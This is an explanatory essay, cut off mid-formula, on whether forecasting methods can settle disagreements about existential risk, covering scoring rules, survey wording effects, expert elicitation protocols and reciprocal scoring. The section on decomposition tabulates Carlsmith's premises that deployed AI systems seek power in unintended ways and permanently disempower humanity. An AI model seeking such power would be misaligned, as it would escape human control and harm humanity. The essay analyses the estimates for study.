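# Can better forecasting methods resolve disagreements about existential risk, and what would count as resolution?

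## What is the disagreement, and why can forecasts about it not simply be scored?

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The candidates researchers discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), alongside natural events such as a large asteroid impact. Well-informed people's probability estimates for these dangers differ by factors of ten or more. Forecasters in other fields usually settle such disagreements by writing down their probabilities, waiting for the outcome and computing who did better. This works for rain and elections, but it mostly fails for extinction, as much because of the arithmetic as because of the length of the wait.

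### The terms and the gap

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides these outcomes into four classes. Humanity could go extinct. It could survive but stagnate permanently, for instance after an "unrecovered collapse", in which it loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. It could reach technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form. Or it could reach maturity without such flaws but be ruined later.

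Definitions of existential risk vary. Greaves (2023) surveys rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. One definition in United States law (GovInfo) includes only outcomes that would result in human extinction. "Global catastrophe" is a broader term, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) lists thresholds for it in *Extinction of the human species* that range from 10 million deaths to a tenth of the world's population.

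A forecasting question needs an outcome that a judge could check, so organisers tend to ask about extinction, or about a death toll, by a fixed date. Existential catastrophe also includes unrecoverable collapse, but that is harder to judge because nobody in 2100 could tell whether a collapsed civilisation would recover in 2300.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk questions in 2022. Writing with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Extinction here means a world population below 5,000. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers select for their record of accurate forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes that record as covering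 short time horizons, which in practice means questions resolved within about two years. Each group therefore has a different claim to be believed, since the experts know the subject and the superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though mostly on other subjects.

The 3% and 0.38% figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. They are not frequencies, because nobody has observed many civilisations building advanced AI and counted how many survived. Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. He gives the example of a cave that happens to be empty but is still unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there.

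Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the people who carried it out could not rule out the disaster. A single outcome is therefore little evidence of whether a subjective probability was reasonable, unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. Judging a forecaster requires a series of forecasts and a rule for combining them.

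### Two scoring rules

Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score for weather forecasters that they could not improve by hedging. His measure, which now carries his name, is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, gives the usual form for yes-or-no questions: the loss is (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% for rain loses (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds a matching term for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

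The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast of rain scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. A perfect score is zero, and there is no lower limit.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster maximizes their expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines the property formally. If higher scores are better and S(P, Q) is the score a forecaster expects from announcing P while believing Q, a rule is strictly proper when S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), with equality only when P and Q are the same.

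A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain minimizes their expected Brier loss by saying 70%. Their expected loss is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 if they say 100% and 0.25 if they say 50%. Some natural-looking scoring rules instead encourage misreporting. If the loss were the absolute difference between the forecast q and the outcome y, a person who believed there was a 3% chance of extinction would expect to lose about 0.058 by saying 3% and only 0.030 by saying zero.

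At small probabilities the Brier and logarithmic rules behave differently, as the two medians from 2022 show.

| Forecast of extinction | Brier loss if humanity survives | Brier loss if it does not | Log score if humanity survives | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | −0.030 | −3.51 |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.99 | −0.004 | −5.57 |

If the catastrophe happened, the two forecasts would get nearly the same Brier score, but their logarithmic scores would differ by two points. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer the logarithmic rule because it is more sensitive to such differences and because it penalizes false certainty more severely. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that.

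Some scholars would penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because they consider underestimates the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues would keep the asymmetry out of the scoring and let policymakers apply it once they have unbiased forecasts. That seems right, since an asymmetric rule would reward people for exaggerating, and nobody could then tell what they really believed. A proper scoring rule encourages people to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may not be stable, because people tend to overweight a remote possibility when a question draws their attention to it and to ignore it otherwise.

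### Why the rules do not reach 2100

A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 cannot be scored for 78 years. By then, as Karger and colleagues point out, the time to act on it may have passed. The delay also deprives forecasters of the feedback they learn from, which a weather forecaster gets the next morning. Researchers can score the short-run questions asked alongside the long-run ones, but this does not score the forecasts for 2100 themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-run questions with answers by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

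Extinction would also leave nobody to pay or be paid, so, as Bostrom remarks, only a fool would bet on it. Suppose a sponsor promises payments in 2100 according to the Brier rule, and a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of extinction. If extinction comes, no money changes hands, so only the cases in which humanity survives affect what she earns. Her loss in those cases is q², where q is the probability she announces, so she earns the most by announcing zero, whatever she believes. The logarithmic rule gives the same result. Both rules are strictly proper for events such as rain, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but for extinction they reward optimism. Researchers have looked for substitutes that pay out sooner.

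Extinction forecasts are also hard to score because human extinction can happen at most once. Rain recurs, so a 30% forecast of it can be tested. Brier gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scores 0.19 on his scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, whereas someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The difference reflects skill in telling wet periods from dry ones. With a longer series of 85 forecasts, he could group them by stated probability and compare each group with how often it actually rained. By contrast, every extinction question whose date has passed has resolved "no", so pooling those questions would give a perfect score to anyone who always said zero.

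A forecaster can sometimes manage with a single case if it belongs to a family of similar ones, a reference class. For certain natural hazards such a family exists. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the impact of an asteroid more than a kilometre across in the coming century, which rests on tracking the asteroids themselves. He also cites a calculation from the survival record of the genus *Homo* that puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or under 0.01% over 77 years. (Even this bound has a critic, who objects that it leaves out the ways in which old hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.)

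The base rate of extinction depends on which past cases are counted, and that choice is open to dispute. Extinction looks normal among species, some 99% of which have died out, but extremely rare when measured against the years that humans have lived through. Neither rate carries over to human-made dangers, which Bostrom describes as threats that humanity has no track record of surviving.

Forecasters are left with arguments, which can be wrong. Bostrom notes that when an analysis finds a small risk, the chance that the analysis has a hidden flaw may be much larger than the risk it estimates. Suppose an argument puts some risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is badly flawed and the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the original estimate. Two careful people who accept the same argument can therefore give very different estimates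 only because they disagree about how often such arguments fail. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the 2022 tournament, acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

### How much survival would prove

Time will favour one side, but very slowly. Suppose that in 2023 two forecasters, Ann and Ben, put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 20% and 0.12% respectively. Both assume that the chance of extinction is the same in every year that humanity reaches. Over 77 years, that works out to about 0.29% a year for Ann and about 0.0016% for Ben.

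Suppose ten years pass without human extinction. Ann gave this outcome a probability of 0.8^(10/77), or 0.971, and Ben gave it 0.9998. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcome is on Ben's view than on Ann's, is 0.9998 / 0.971, or about 1.03. An onlooker who began with even odds between the two views would move to 50.7% for Ben.

Waiting until 2100 helps only a little. The ratio for survival over the whole period is 0.9988 / 0.80, or about 1.25, which would leave the onlooker 55.5% confident in the lower forecast. At these yearly rates, humanity would have to survive for about 1,040 years for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. Extinction by 2100 would favour Ann by 0.20 / 0.0012, or roughly 167 to 1, but no onlooker would be alive to use that evidence.

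Scoring the forecasts would not settle which is better. If humanity reaches 2100, Ben scores better, with a Brier loss close to zero against Ann's 0.04. But he would have a four in five chance of scoring better even if Ann's 20% were correct.

The result changes if Ann expects the danger to come early. In the table, her total stays at 20% while the share that falls in the first ten years varies.

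| Where Ann places her 20% | Likelihood ratio for Ben after ten quiet years | Ratio for Ben if humanity reaches 2100 | Ann's forecast for the remaining years, after ten quiet ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 77 years | 1.03 | 1.25 | 17.6% |
| 15 points in the first ten years | 1.18 | 1.25 | 5.9% |
| All 20 points in the first ten years | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0% |

If a forecast puts most of the risk in the early years, survival provides evidence against it sooner, but no more evidence in total. Compared with a forecast of no risk, survival counts against a 20% forecast by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.20), or 1.25. Survival is strong evidence only against forecasts that disaster is nearly certain. If someone gave a 95% chance of extinction within ten years, surviving that decade would count against their forecast by about 20 to 1.

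The last column instead concerns the gap itself. If Ann's risk is spread evenly, her forecast falls to 17.6% only because fewer years remain, and Ben's falls in proportion. If 15 points of her risk are in the first decade, her own timetable implies a drop to 5.9%. Much of the gap would then close by 2033, but an onlooker would have learned little about whose 2023 forecast was better.

The reasoning so far treats human survival as the only evidence. Ten years also bring wars, treaties, laboratory accidents and new machines. If Ann and Ben had made different predictions about those, the outcomes could be far more informative than survival alone.

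### What a method could improve

Even without a final score, a forecasting method might help in three ways, though success in one does not guarantee success in the others. First, it might improve individual judgments. Ann may notice that she has given extinction by 2030 a higher probability than extinction by 2050, which cannot be right. Correcting the error is useful even if it doesn't bring her estimate closer to Ben's.

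It might also narrow the gap. This effect is the easiest to measure, but it is probably also the easiest to misinterpret, because Ann and Ben could settle on 2% out of politeness or fatigue, without any new evidence.

A better forecasting method might also clarify what a disagreement consists of. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if developers first build systems far more capable than people. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that they will, and a 25% chance of extinction if they do, so her overall estimate is 20%. Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that they will, and a 0.2% chance of extinction if they do, so his is 0.12%. Their overall estimates are as far apart as before, but they now know that they nearly agree about whether developers will build such systems, and that they differ by a factor of 125 on the chance of extinction if that happens.

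## How much of the gap comes from the way the question is asked?

Ann's 20% and Ben's 0.12% amount to a disagreement only if the numbers reflect what they believe. Survey answers also depend on the answer format, any examples printed beside the question, and the exact outcome named. If these details can change an answer tenfold, they may account for part of a tenfold gap between two groups.

### A 600,000-fold change

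Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he wondered at first whether asking the specialists had added anything.

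The researchers then gave the same sample a different form. It listed ten events of known probability, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. The median was now 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although respondents had learned nothing new about AI.

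Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, it is unclear which change mattered. The examples may have worked as anchors, numbers that people stay close to because they have just seen them. A percentage scale may also anchor people, but towards higher numbers, between 1 and 99. When the institute ran the survey again without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the smallest probability left on the list. Karger suggests that these people may have no feel for such numbers, or that they may choose the lowest option on any scale to signal that the risk is very low. Either way, it is hard to treat 2% or 1 in 30 million as a measurement of what the public believes.

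The effect of question format doesn't by itself show that the gap between experts and superforecasters is an artefact. The ratio between their answers changes only if one group is more sensitive to the format than the other. If the new question format divided both groups' answers by the same number, the experts' answers would still be eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller in both groups than among the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. The reader supposed, for the sake of argument, that superforecasters' answers would fall a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold, which would make the medians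 0.00038% and 0.0003% and nearly close the gap. Both commenters were guessing, and as of Karger's 2024 interview the institute had not yet tried the second form on either group.

Experts also differ enormously when the numbers are small. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, presents survey data in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Some of that spread reflects real differences of opinion. But hardly anyone can have evidence that separates 1 in a billion from 1 in 100 billion, so much of the variation at the low end probably comes from how people pick a very small number.

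### Changes of wording

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents got a narrower question, which covered only cases where these outcomes resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Those cases cannot be more probable than the broader set that includes them, so the wording of the narrower question seems to have raised the answers.

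Other differences in wording change the outcome people are forecasting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded AI development" was 70%. That wording assumes that nobody intervenes, and the respondents had chosen to attend. Comparing the 70% with the superforecasters' 0.38% would mix a difference of opinion with differences in outcome, assumptions and sample.

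Even within one study, the size of the gap depends on the outcome. The 2022 tournament also asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Domain experts put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. The gap is larger for extinction as a ratio (six against about two) but larger for catastrophe in percentage points (eleven against five). In a later study that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, people who disagreed about AI risk gave much closer answers when a question covered a thousand years and included more disasters than extinction alone.

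### Why small probabilities are hard to state

Few people get practice judging one-in-10,000 events. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI. She put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%, but may have meant only that it was unlikely.

Percentages also make large differences near zero look small. If someone believes a risk is 1 in 10,000 and rounds it up to 1%, their answer is off by less than one percentage point but is 100 times what they believe. The error is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, the distance from 0.01% to 1% is about the same as the distance from 50% to 99%.

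Errors near zero also skew upward, because nobody can give a probability below zero. If everyone in a sample believes the probability is one in a million, but three in every hundred misread the question and answer 50%, the average rises to 1.5%. Reporting medians removes this problem, but it doesn't correct a distortion that most respondents share.

Training in statistics may not remove such distortions either. In *An Experimental Study of the Auction-Value of an Uncertain Outcome*, Preston and Baratta (1948) had people bid for gambles with stated odds. The subjects, including professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology, bid as though small probabilities were larger than they were. Because they were told the odds, the experiment concerns how people use small probabilities more than how they estimate them.

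Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that tournaments give forecasters response options suited to probabilities far below 1%, and let them practise on such probabilities in simulated worlds. Researchers can test these remedies on rare events with known frequencies. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal stings are probably more common and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is around 1 in 50,000.

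One good guess is little evidence that reference events help, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether they help on average. The forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment to compare ways of asking. In its early results, some formats did better than others on low-probability questions, but it had only a few hundred people's forecasts, and Karger did not know whether the finding would hold up. In a discussion of the institute's research plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, one reader suggested comparative judgements, in which people say which of two events is more likely before they give any number.

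This lesson is hard to apply to extinction, which has no base rate, whereas lightning deaths do. Karger suggests moving toward extinction questions in stages, for instance by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the risk. This would show whether a question format still helps when the base rate is less relevant, but it would not test whether the format helps with extinction itself.

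### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Changing the response format improves how one person states a belief. Structured protocols also control how experts share information and how an organiser combines their answers.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously, usually with reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary, and the experts revise their answers without learning who said what. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle, and the facilitator then takes the median or mean. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative person.

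*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The method narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from a factor of a hundred to a factor of about two, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were better than the first.

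Evidence on accuracy comes from questions whose answers are known. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi beat the plain average of individual answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. These results support Delphi as a way to improve group judgement, but most such studies used questions that researchers could answer quickly, often with students as subjects.

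The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates and adds open discussion. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. When the question is about a quantity, the expert also states how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out differences in evidence and in how people read the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these second estimates without requiring agreement.

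*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a survey of the field, credits conservation biologists with important innovations in quantifying risk and recommends that students of existential risk get to know them better. In one test of IDEA from that discipline, Hemming and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*) divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled group judgements were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. That last benefit would carry over to extinction questions, since people don't have to wait for the outcome to notice that they have read "extinction" differently.

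Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by their performance.

1. The analyst collects calibration questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not.
2. For each quantity, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert whose percentiles are right will see 5% of true values fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.
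3. The analyst compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ, by computing I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I. This is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.
4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in narrower ranges.
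5. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by informativeness. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. If 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true values fall in the first expert's four ranges, that expert's calibration score is about 0.62. The second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the score is about 0.00014. The second expert scores higher for informativeness because of the narrow ranges, but not nearly enough to offset a more than 4,000-fold difference in calibration.

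In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used some of the calibration questions from each of 33 professional studies to weight the experts, then scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting experts by their performance did better than weighting them equally in 26 of the studies. This is stronger evidence than convergence because it measures accuracy on questions that were not used to set the weights.

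Existential risk lacks most of the conditions the classical model needs. Calibration questions must resemble the question of interest closely enough for skill to transfer, and human extinction has no past cases to draw them from. The nearest substitutes are questions about possible precursors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* mentions one that will have an answer by 2030, the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Superforecasters and domain experts both predicted about two, so unless their ranges differ, the answer will do little to change their relative weights. Twenty such questions would also test only percentiles between 5 and 95, so they could not show whether one person's one-in-a-thousand forecasts deserve more trust than another's one-in-thirty forecasts.

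Delphi and IDEA can be used without known answers, as the bomb estimates show, but then no one can tell whether the estimates have become more accurate or only converged. All these protocols also need busy people to stay involved. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, reports that meetings take a lot of time, while exercises that let experts answer separately by email or online often have low response and engagement.

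### Breaking the question into parts

Forecasters can also avoid estimating a tiny probability directly by dividing the unlikely event into steps, each with a probability in a more familiar range, and multiplying. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that gain power in ways their developers did not intend. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises hold. The last column shows the estimates of a hypothetical critic who finds every premise half as likely.

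| Premise | Carlsmith | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at tasks that confer power | 65% | 32.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 40% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20% |
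| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 32.5% |
| This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 47.5% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.08%** |

The two never differ by more than a factor of two on any premise, but their products differ by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. An eightfold gap like the one in the 2022 tournament would require a factor of only about 1.4 on each of six premises. Two people could therefore find each other reasonable at every step and still reach very different final estimates, with no single premise that accounts for the gap.

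Decomposition can also show where a gap comes from, as it did for Ann and Ben. Someone who was certain of Carlsmith's first two premises and his last, but kept his other numbers, would still arrive at only 10.4%. Anyone with a much higher estimate has to disagree with him about the middle three, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and how far a failure would spread.

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later asked a group of them about the premises, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the Premises in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* (2023). Their overall estimate was lower than his, which had meanwhile risen above 10%. Decomposition had neither kept his estimate stable nor brought the superforecasters to agree with it.

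Some critics think that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes estimates too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each about 50% and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one outcome cannot show that 2% was unreasonable. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher than 50%.

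The same problem can arise with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each of three premises has an 80% chance of holding if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each premise taken alone then looks 50% likely, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three hold is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Carlsmith states his premises conditionally to avoid this error, but it takes effort to imagine that several doubtful things have already happened and judge the next one afresh.

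A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Engineers' fault trees can represent alternative causes as well as successive steps, whereas Carlsmith's product covers one family of causes up to one date. It therefore does not estimate all existential risk from AI, and the gap between it and a broader estimate is partly a difference in scope.

However, listing alternative causes can bias answers upwards. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% when asked about the whole category. When others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total came to 73%. Two forecasters with the same beliefs may therefore give different estimates, because multiplying steps can make one's too low and adding up causes can make the other's too high. To check for this, each could make the estimate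 both ways and explain any difference before comparing estimates with anyone else.

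## Can forecasters be rewarded for accuracy when the answer comes too late?

Better answer formats help people state what they believe, but don't give them a reason to check it carefully. A proper scoring rule gives them that reason when they forecast rain, but not when they forecast extinction by 2100, because the outcome comes too late to reward them. Researchers have therefore looked for something they can observe sooner and base rewards on, such as other people's forecasts or the price of a long-term loan.

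### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can pay them within days, even if the question is about 2100.

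The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. He used the contest to explain how prices can drift away from real value. Karger and colleagues wanted a method for finding the truth, so they had to show that their game can reward careful work.

In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can submit zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. The game has three equilibria, meaning sets of answers where no forecaster gains by changing only their own. If the other two submit zero, the third does best by also submitting zero, so agreement on zero is as stable as agreement on the carefully modelled answer.

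The lazy outcomes disappear if the players know that at least one of them always does the work and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer. Matching the diligent player is then the only way to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The second assumption is doubtful for extinction, since AI experts and superforecasters both worked on the question in 2022 and reached very different estimates.

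Karger and colleagues also give a version in which effort varies continuously. The true value is θ. A forecaster who puts in effort e gets a private estimate of θ that is correct on average, with variance 1/e, and then submits a forecast f. Her payoff is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the amount her effort subtracts from her payoff. Because everyone's estimates are correct on average, her own estimate is her best guess of both θ and f̄, so she submits it. With many forecasters, f̄ approaches θ, and her expected loss from imprecision is (α + π)/e. A larger prize increases this loss at any given level of effort, so she works harder, even though nobody has observed θ.

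### Two experiments

The first experiment used questions whose answers would be known within weeks, so that the researchers could check accuracy. In early June 2021, online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly divided the participants among three conditions, and 1,284 remained after exclusions. Seventeen superforecasters also took the same survey.

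| Group | People | Basis of the prizes | Median error score | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Random draw | −0.34 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | 135 |

The error scores are relative to the control group's average, and lower is better. Both kinds of prize improved accuracy over the control group, and their scores did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of percentiles instead of the middle estimate, Brier scoring did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

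These results support reciprocal scoring, but they came from unusually favourable conditions. Participants had to match the forecasts of superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes, and so had an incentive to be accurate. On an extinction question, each team would be predicting the forecasts of another team that nobody could score against the real outcome either.

The second experiment came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 that year under existing policy and under 13 alternatives, such as an immediate federal mask mandate. Nobody can observe deaths under a mandate that was never imposed, so forecasts for such alternatives can never be checked. The teams could not communicate with each other, yet their rankings of the policies by estimated lives saved had a correlation of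 0.83.

The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than the first experiment's results. They ranked a ban on large gatherings among the least effective policies, which fits later research. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Neither comparison is exact, because the definitions differ between studies. The median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the actual number was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average.

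### When one forecaster has better evidence

Critics worry that reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting conventional opinion. Suppose a virologist thinks there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, then reads an obscure article that raises her estimate to 5%. She expects the other team's median to be 5% if its members find and accept the article, and 1% if they don't. If the penalty is the squared distance between her forecast and their median, her best forecast is the average of those two possible medians, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

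Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make private evidence rare. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The virologist should then submit 4.98%, almost exactly what she believes.

This reply depends on how easy the evidence is to find and whether one person who finds it can convince a whole team. If each person has a 1% chance of finding the article, the other team will miss it about 60% of the time, and her best forecast drops to 2.6%. If each person has a 10% chance but the other team is as likely to dismiss the article as accept it, her best forecast is 3%. If nobody else could have seen the article, she does best by ignoring it and submitting 1%.

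Reciprocal scoring can pull forecasts towards received opinion even without secret evidence. In the model above, forecasters start with no shared view. Suppose instead that they have all seen a published estimate, and each then forms a private one that is equally reliable. An honest forecaster would give the two equal weight. But if she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth (π = 9α), the weight on her private estimate falls to 1/11 in equilibrium, because she expects the others to rely on the published estimate and so relies on it more herself.

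The dispute over AI has both problems. Most of the experts' arguments are public, and many superforecasters have read them without being convinced. An expert who puts the risk of AI extinction at 3% and wants to match a panel of superforecasters should therefore submit something near 0.38%, the superforecasters' published median. Participants can now guess the other team's leanings on this question without doing the work, and Karger and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 proposal that the method breaks down in that case.

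The same proposal includes a partial remedy called "shadowing". Forecasters give their own probability for a long-run event and also predict the other team's median. Organisers can then see whether the two differ, but only the prediction of the median earns a quick prize, so they still rely on forecasters' goodwill for the other number. The proposal describes reciprocal scores as a "silver standard" that needs checking against real outcomes, and includes the caveat that two teams may converge because they share a misconception. In the model, if everyone's sources are wrong in the same direction, f̄ is wrong too, and no forecaster loses money for the error.

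### Paying for honest opinions

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a way to reward honesty when nobody will ever learn the right answer. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will choose each option. Someone who chooses option k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + w Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

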